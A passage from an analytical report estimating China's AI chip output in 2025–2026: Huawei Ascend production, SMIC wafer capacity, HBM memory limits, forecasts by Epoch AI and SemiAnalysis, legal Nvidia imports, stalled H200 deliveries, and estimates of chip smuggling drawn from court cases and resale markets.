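Adding dies reduces yield less than enlarging them, because the manufacturer can test each die before assembly and discard the bad ones. But assembly can also fail. If each part had a 99% chance of being attached correctly, a package with six parts would succeed 94% of the time and one with 16 parts only 85%. Each failure of the larger package would also waste more good silicon and memory.

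Nvidia is using the same method with denser dies. TSMC plans packages for 2026 with 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die, and packages for 2028 with 14 times that area. Huawei can therefore meet its targets and still fall further behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in rated performance per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027.

### Systems of thousands of chips

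Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. In its 384-chip CloudMatrix system, which fills 16 racks, any chip can send data to any other at its full rate of 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 large systems like these built from the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

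Published sizes for the next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, differ. Epoch AI lists it at up to 8,192 chips, due in the last quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reported in September that the 950 was already in commercial service and that its successor raised the maximum from 1,024 chips to 4,096. Epoch AI describes the full 950 design as eight linked groups of 1,024, so each system in service may be a single group.

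Any comparison with Nvidia depends heavily on the number of chips. At 2 PFLOPS per chip on four-bit numbers, 1,024 chips provide about 2,000 PFLOPS and 8,192 provide about 16,400. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s, at 13.5 PFLOPS each, provides about 970.

In the 8,192-chip design, Huawei can no longer guarantee full speed between every pair of chips. Huawei says each chip can send 1 terabyte of data a second into the shared network, but messages to distant chips may have to queue. Such delays matter less for some AI models, such as mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many specialised parts and use only a few for each piece of text. Spreading the parts over many chips produces a lot of messages, but Huawei says 96% of them are only two bytes long. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how the network performs on other work.

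Connecting thousands of chips in the usual way also uses a lot of power. Huawei's 4,096-chip system instead turns electrical signals into light a few centimetres from each chip. The company says this avoids 48,000 conventional optical modules and saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. Huawei also claims the design doubles the time between faults.

Large systems help developers get more out of the chips Huawei can supply, but they don't increase the supply. A system that makes up for slow chips by using more of them also uses more of SMIC's wafers.

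### Stacking logic vertically

Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which splits a processor's circuits between two dies and bonds one on top of the other. The dies connect through tiny copper pads, a technique called hybrid bonding. Some signals can then take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the chip, which saves time and power.

The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claims of 55% higher density on the same process and power savings of 41% to 66%, depending on the part of the chip. Outside evidence on how much logic Huawei has stacked is mixed. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) notes that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. But Bùi describes major blocks that span both dies,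 with most of a core's arithmetic circuits on the upper die and its cache directly below. About 80,000 vertical connections pass through the lower die, and the space around them takes up about 8% of its usable area.

The density figure counts two layers as one. This makes sense in a phone, where space is limited, but two stacked dies still use two dies' worth of wafer, so stacking doesn't increase the number of transistors SMIC can make. Counting this way also raises the density figures of other companies' stacked chips. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, on this basis, a stacked AI chip from the American company AMD reaches 460 MTr/mm² in 2026, while Huawei's roadmap reaches 295 in 2031.

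Large AI dies are much harder to stack than phone dies. If the manufacturer bonds whole wafers together, it cannot choose which dies to pair, and both dies in a pair have to work. At the defect density assumed above, both would work in 49% of pairs of 137 mm² dies, 12% of pairs of 400 mm² dies and less than 2% of pairs of 800 mm² dies, before any bonding faults. Testing dies first and bonding them individually would avoid much of this loss, but it means handling and aligning every die separately. Stacked AI chips are also harder to cool, because the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other, and an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor.

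Huawei has some advantages in stacking chips. China has a large packaging industry, the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, and US export controls do not cover most of the bonding equipment. Huawei also plans several more generations of stacked phone chips before it stacks an AI chip. Epoch AI's timetable puts the first stacked Ascend in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack dies made on a far denser process.

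### China's own EUV machines

China has a prototype EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers completed it in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It had generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. In August 2026, James still described it as a prototype that had made no chips.

The main weakness is the optics. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machines use extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss makes these mirrors for ASML. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the Chinese team had struggled to obtain comparable optics. The team had salvaged parts from older ASML machines and used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. These parts may be enough to build one machine, but a factory would need a dependable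 supply of them.

A separate effort became public in October 2026, when the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that the company claimed to have used 90% domestic parts, but that mass production was three to five years away and that power and long-term stability were major problems. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. With less light, each exposure takes longer, so a 15-watt source would print wafers at well under a tenth of their speed.

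Forecasts of when China will have a usable EUV machine of its own vary widely. The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, while people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years". Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that China announced a DUV machine several years ago but that he had yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production.

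Some of these forecasts are compatible, because a machine can make its first working chip long before it can run in a factory every day. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that commercial chips followed only in 2019. China could move faster. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and that China had the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV works. But even if the first chips appear in 2030, mass production would probably take several more years. The government's 2028 target is therefore a poor guide to when SMIC could use EUV for AI chips.

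### What kind of limit the "7nm ceiling" is

Physics limits what a DUV machine can print in one exposure, but SMIC's N+3 process is already denser than TSMC's original 7nm process, and N+4 could match TSMC's N5. Quadruple patterning can produce pitches well below those on N+3 if the manufacturer is willing to pay for the extra steps and the lost dies.

The limit is therefore mainly economic, and it constrains SMIC less than it would a foundry that had to compete with TSMC. Huawei cannot take its designs to TSMC, and the Chinese government wants domestic chips even if they cost more, so both have reasons to accept yields and prices that an ordinary customer would refuse. But spending more cannot remove the limit altogether while lithography machines are scarce, because every extra exposure or discarded die uses capacity that could have gone toward other chips.

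A Chinese EUV machine could eventually lift the limit, though probably not for mass production before the early or mid-2030s. Until then, SMIC will probably keep introducing denser processes, but their names will be a poor guide to how many large AI dies it can make. That number depends on its yields and on how many wafers its machines can process.

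## Estimates of how many AI chips China makes

Huawei and SMIC do not publish how many AI chips they make. Huawei's count of more than 1,000 large systems shipped is little help, because, as AsiaOne noted, the company did not say how many chips each one contains. Analysts therefore estimate output from the supply of parts. They work out how many chips the logic dies would allow and how many the memory would allow, and take the smaller number:

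chips allowed by logic = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip

chips allowed by memory = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

output = the smaller of the two × packaging yield

Packaging plants could set a third limit if they cannot assemble that many chips.

The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip that uses HBM, shows how memory supply can limit output. If SMIC gives Huawei 5,000 wafers a month, Huawei gets 60,000 a year. Ignoring waste at the edges, each wafer has room for 177 of the chip's 400 mm² dies, and at the 35% yield calculated earlier, about 62 of them work. That gives Huawei 3.7 million working dies a year, enough for 1.86 million chips with two dies each. But each chip also needs four HBM stacks, so if Huawei has 1.2 million stacks, it can assemble only 300,000 chips. If 80% of the assembled packages work, the rate Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, Huawei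 ends the year with 240,000 chips and more than 3 million unused logic dies. Because it already has more dies than it can use, extra wafers would not raise output, but doubling the memory supply would double it.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a wafer takes about eight months to become a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that speed, wafers that SMIC starts after April don't become finished chips until the following year, so its capacity at the end of a year is a poor guide to that year's output.

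### SMIC's advanced capacity

In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei gave a much lower starting point. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), Nikkei's sources put China's total output of such wafers at under 20,000 in February 2026. They said China wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some mentioned a target of adding another 500,000 by 2030.

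Capacity can exceed output, but SMIC had little reason to leave more than half of its best lines idle, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. Tom's Hardware gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for all processes at 22nm and below. If that is right, SemiAnalysis's 45,000 is too high for 7nm alone.

AI chips need a modest part of either total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. On the assumptions in the example above, these would take about 3,600 wafers a month, which is 6% of SemiAnalysis's capacity figure for 2026 and 18% of Nikkei's 20,000. Phones probably need more, since thirty million Kirin processors of 140 mm² each would take about 7,000 wafers a month at a 70% yield. Huawei could make several times as many AI chip dies without giving up any phones if SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month, but if SMIC can process only 20,000,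 Huawei's phones and AI chips already use at least half of them.

James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. This figure covers the whole company, which mostly makes older chips, so it does not show that the N+2 and N+3 lines were full. Revenue reached another record in the third quarter. Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the better-than-expected result to power, specialty memory and controller chips for AI systems. Zhao also said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until at least mid-2028.

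### How customers divide SMIC's wafers

The most detailed breakdown is in *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's column published by TMTPost in July 2026. It gives Huawei 43% of N+2 capacity, the AI chip designer Cambricon 9% to 11%, and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 5% to 8%. The ranking is plausible, but the column cites no source for the shares, and its figures are inconsistent. It equates Huawei's 43% with 15,000 wafers a month, which is only 21% of the 70,000 it gives as the total.

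The column also puts SMIC's supply at 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for 4.2 million. At the column's figure of 70,000 wafers a month, that is only three chips per wafer, or six if SMIC averaged half that capacity over the year. The example above gives 31 Ascend 950s per wafer before packaging. The column's capacity figure therefore does not support its claimed shortage of 1.6 million chips.

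Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, including 300,000 of its two most advanced models, according to Bloomberg figures in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Goldman Sachs had expected it to make 142,000 in 2025. About 20% of Cambricon's largest dies work, according to Bloomberg. TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that competition for N+2 wafers could sharply limit the increase in production.

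### The stockpile of foreign memory

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

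Epoch AI estimates what was left for 2026:

- It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks. At 16 gigabytes (GB) each, that is about 166 million GB.
- Huawei used about 122 million GB in late 2024 and 2025. This covers 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each, plus the memory lost in the 20% of packages that failed.
- The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for another 280,000 working 910Cs.

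Smuggled memory may have made the stockpile last longer. Epoch AI estimated the amount smuggled from unusually high revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in smuggling, converting the excess into memory at $15 per GB. It estimates that smuggling in 2025 left enough extra memory in the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs, but calls this figure highly speculative.

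Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that the two distributors' route had closed. But *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were still getting HBM through third countries. Some of it arrived in partly assembled modules, and the companies could remove the memory and use it in Chinese chips.

### How much HBM CXMT makes

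Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will have to get its HBM through smuggling or from Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. But Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a blog post from May, reports that CXMT was moving about 60,000 wafers, or 20% of its output, to HBM3 and aimed to start mass production by the end of 2026.

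The lower estimate has better support. CXMT's listing filings show that about 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory, and its prospectus does not mention HBM. CXMT also has a financial reason to delay HBM, because a wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits and a memory shortage had made those bits very profitable. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to increase HBM production anyway, partly because of government pressure.

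Low yields reduce the supply further. Wang and colleagues assume that about 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70% of the output survives stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%. These figures are for stacks of eight dies. Wang and colleagues expect lower yields for stacks of twelve.

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's wafer figures but treats them as rates reached at the end of each year. It also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use memory from wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's HBM production grew steadily during 2026, it started an average of about 9,000 HBM wafers a month over that period, not 30,000. These two adjustments cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

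### How Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around the shortage

The 950PR lets Huawei use logic dies before it has HBM for them. It has 128 GB of memory, as much as the 910C, but only half the bandwidth. Tom's Hardware describes this memory as HBM that Huawei developed with CXMT, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Huawei was also mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM.

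Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it lists with either 144 GB or 96 GB of memory. Epoch AI concludes that the 96 GB version uses stacks of eight memory dies, which are easier for CXMT to make than stacks of twelve. Both versions have the same bandwidth, so the smaller one is probably not a 144 GB chip with a faulty stack.

The 950PR's slower memory makes it best suited to prefill, the processing of prompts. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese companies wanting to train large models on domestic chips still had to wait for the 950DT.

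### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The last column of the table is calculated from the chips' rated speeds, which are about 0.5 H100e for either version of the 950 and 0.77 H100e for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
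| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Epoch AI estimates the total at 880,000 H100e, slightly more than the sum of these rounded figures. About two-fifths of that total depends on foreign HBM.

Over the same year, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the rated speed, so its total output is just under 4% of Nvidia's. That figure rises to only 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei.

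The estimate of 1.5 million units fits with other evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. At the 2025 average price of roughly $9,200, $12 billion would equal sales of about 1.3 million chips. Epoch AI's breakdown by type is less certain, because the figure for the 950PR is Huawei's reported production target and the figures for smuggled memory are partly guesswork.

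The disagreement over CXMT has little effect on the comparison with Nvidia. If CXMT and XMC supplied twice as much HBM as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei could make another 240,000 950DTs, which would raise its share from 3.8% to about 4.3%.

Epoch AI also estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028, when it would reach about 1 million H100e a year. These figures leave out the 950PR, so they understate what China could make without foreign memory. Adding 750,000 950PRs would raise the 2026 share to about 2%.

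In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which together make a gap of nearly 200 times in total computing power. Epoch AI expects the difference in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028 but the difference in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a total gap of about 100 times. More memory alone would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than in 2026. Huawei's chips using Chinese HBM would come closer to Nvidia's in total memory bandwidth, providing 1.4% as much in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

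### Other Chinese makers

Huawei makes only about half of Chinese-branded AI chips. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million of them in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. Huawei shipped 812,000, T-Head 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 116,000 each.

Huawei's share of computing power is larger because most of its competitors' chips are slower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, adds up all the chips that the main Chinese designers have sold or shipped over several years:

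| Designer | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Five smaller companies | 195,000 | 36,700 |

By this count, Huawei designed 51% of the chips, but they account for 78% of the total computing power of 904,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's 90% confidence range for the total is 560,000 to 1.1 million. If Huawei's share is still close to 80% in 2026, all Chinese designers together will make about 1.1 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's output.

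Some of these chips come from foreign factories. TMTPost's column cites a report that Kunlunxin relied mainly on Samsung to make its chips and was moving production to SMIC. It also says T-Head has moved orders from TSMC. If so, some of SMIC's additional AI wafers will replace foreign production without increasing the number of chips available in China.

DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's total, so DIGITIMES must be counting a narrower group of chips. It expects the Chinese chips to make up about 13% of the world's units. This is compatible with Epoch AI's much lower percentages, which compare Chinese chips' computing power with Nvidia's alone.

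### Whether wafers or memory run out first

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI consider HBM the main limit on Chinese production. The July DIGITIMES commentary *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) emphasises SMIC's wafers instead. Liang and Li call wafers a more immediate constraint than design ability but do not rank them above memory, so the disagreement is smaller than the difference in emphasis suggests. DIGITIMES's forecast mentions both low yields and unstable HBM supply.

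What limits output probably depends on the company and the chip. Huawei seems to get more of SMIC's advanced wafers than any other AI chip designer, so HBM is likely to limit its output of 950DTs. The 950PR does not seem to need HBM, so wafers, packaging or the supply of slower memory must limit its output. Demand is not the limit, because the chip's price reportedly rose by about 20% and Tom's Hardware expected 750,000 chips to be too few to meet demand. Smaller designers without guaranteed wafers may run out of logic dies first, as TrendForce feared for Cambricon.

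China's requests suggest that memory was the tighter limit in 2025. During trade talks that year, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. This is not conclusive, because governments may ask for what they think they can get.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, compared with about 300,000 using CXMT's memory. The higher figure depends heavily on their estimate of SMIC's capacity. At the yields used above, 5 million 910Cs would need at least 44,000 wafers a month, most of the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have and more than twice Nikkei's figure. If Nikkei's figure is closer to the truth, extra memory would help Huawei for a while, but the company would soon run short of wafers. Epoch AI says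 its projections based on Chinese HBM become upper limits if logic or packaging runs out first.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department told Congress that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Industry sources cited by McGuire expected Huawei to make 300,000 to 400,000. Huawei shipped about 812,000 by IDC's count, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000.

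The department's estimate of 200,000 could still have been roughly right for chips made entirely in China. TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of export controls. The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so all the Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 contain only about 2 million dies. TSMC could in principle have made all of them, although Patel and colleagues believe SMIC made some. But the estimate was too low by a factor of at least four as a measure of how many new chips Chinese developers would get.

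McGuire published two forecasts in December 2025. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, while its computing output as a share of Nvidia's falls from just under 3% to 1%. The aggressive case assumes twice as many chips in each year, with the share falling from 5% to 4% and then 2%. McGuire described the aggressive figure for 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had already published nearly the same number, which turned out to be right.

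Forecasts for 2026 also need to specify whether they count dies or chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies. That would be enough for up to 800,000 chips with two dies each, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. That may prove right for chips with HBM, of which Epoch AI expects 750,000. But the total is likely to be higher because Huawei found a use for slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models.

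### The case for faster growth

*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward its first Ascend 960 by three quarters, to early 2027, and plans new chips every year until 2029. But if a chip twice as fast as the 950 also needs twice as much HBM, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only half as many chips, with the same total computing power. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the launch event that supply could not keep up.

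New factories could let China make more logic dies. SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*, and Chinese chipmakers together hoped to triple their output of AI chips. Huawei is adding two plants, which Tom's Hardware says could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest buyer.

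The largest potential gain would come from higher memory yields. If CXMT raised its overall HBM yield from 25% to 50%, it would get twice as many stacks from the same wafers. Huawei is designing its own HBM and plans to present it at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A better design could make each stack faster, but CXMT or another manufacturer would still have to produce the memory dies.

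In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, roughly 14 to 20 times its estimated output for 2026. That would still be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

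## Foreign chips bought, smuggled and rented

The rest of Chinese developers' compute comes from foreign chips that are bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. Analysts know most about the legal purchases because the sellers publish their revenue. They learn about smuggling from court cases and journalism, and about renting from the few contracts that have become public.

### Legal purchases through 2025

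ChinaTalk estimated how many chips Chinese customers bought under each version of the US rules, using Epoch AI's sales data:

| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | after October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
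| AMD MI308X | same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

With 3,000 older AMD chips, the total is just over 460,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's 90% range is 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty is about the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and the Chinese share has to be estimated, whereas Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China. The figure for the MI308X looks too high. ChinaTalk describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20 but rates it at 0.66 H100e, more than four times the H20's rating. Using the H20's rating would lower the total by less than 4%.

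Chinese companies bought about 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s provide less than twice as much rated compute in total. Rated compute is a fair way to compare the chips for training, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference.

Other figures for the H20 are similar. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts Chinese imports at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100e, which works out at $12,000 a chip. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia shipped 1 million H20s in 2024. That would leave about half a million for the first months of 2025. Few H20s arrived after that, because China restricted imports soon after the US allowed them again.

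The count leaves out Nvidia's cheaper graphics cards, which may be numerous. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese-branded chips that year. If Wang's percentage also refers to units, Nvidia's share was at least 2 million chips, about four times the number of H20s it seems to have had left to sell. The difference is probably cheaper cards, smuggled chips or both.

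Graphics cards that comply with US rules could soon become more important to China's supply. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, which comply with the rules and are less powerful than the H200. The order is worth over $35 billion at list prices, about twice what China spent on H20s, but Nvidia may not deliver all the cards.

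### The H200s in Hong Kong

Very few H200s had reached China by mid-2026, although the US had approved about ten Chinese buyers. On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional committee that the quantity shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference where possible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000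 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) placed them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and small quantities had entered by indirect routes. The chips in storage would add about 600,000 H100e, more than all the legal purchases in the table.

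The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $12,000 each, the average price of the much cheaper H20, 600,000 H200s would cost $7.2 billion, three times Nvidia's $2.4 billion revenue from such chips in China in its latest quarter. Kessler's testimony also rules out large deliveries before mid-July. Nvidia may have sold most of the chips to server makers elsewhere in Asia and recorded the revenue there, or the two sources may have overestimated the number. The evidence for the standstill is stronger than the evidence for the number of chips involved.

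ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that by 19 November Nvidia was "no longer shipping" the chip to China. Chinese companies could still receive the chips already in Hong Kong if Beijing changed its mind, but they could not count on more.

### Estimating smuggling from court cases

There is no register of smuggled chips, and even Nvidia may not know where its chips end up, because it sells mainly to server makers, which often sell through several distributors. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is over 40% higher than ChinaTalk's total for legal purchases.

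Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. Its diversion estimate starts with chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains outside China, and its resale estimate starts with the sellers of banned chips inside China. The two should give about the same total, since a smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate market and then reach a Chinese buyer.

The diversion estimate uses twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations. Together they cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that:

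- US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100e. The indictment identifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025, but says elsewhere that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did.
- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100e. They may be in storage, at a site Nvidia didn't check or with a buyer outside China, so Epoch AI allows for anything from none to all of them having reached China.

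A simplified calculation shows how these cases become a national estimate. Taking the middle of each range gives 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. The other ten cases add 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Epoch AI assumes that the allegations are about 80% accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000. It also assumes that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of all diversion, so the last step is to divide by 0.25:

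153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000 H100e

The full simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many thousands of times, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The same calculation gives 191,000 H100e if investigators have found 80% of the diversion, and 1.5 million if they have found 10%. Epoch AI chose its median partly by comparison with tax evasion, of which about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. But nobody has measured the rate for AI chips, and a single new indictment on the scale of the Supermicro case would change the estimate considerably.

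### Estimating smuggling from the resale market

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Selling banned chips isn't illegal in China, so sellers advertise and some talk to reporters. In mid-2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell such chips. One seller described an order of 2,000 chips, while many others had only dozens. In 2025, the Financial Times found that sellers had sold more than $1 billion worth of banned chips in about three months, after the US stopped H20 exports. One seller accounted for almost $400 million of that.

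Based on this evidence, Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these figures gives a total of anywhere from fewer than 8,000 to 1.8 million chips a year. The simulation rarely produces either extreme because it mixes large and small sellers. With an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, the median estimate through 2025 is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

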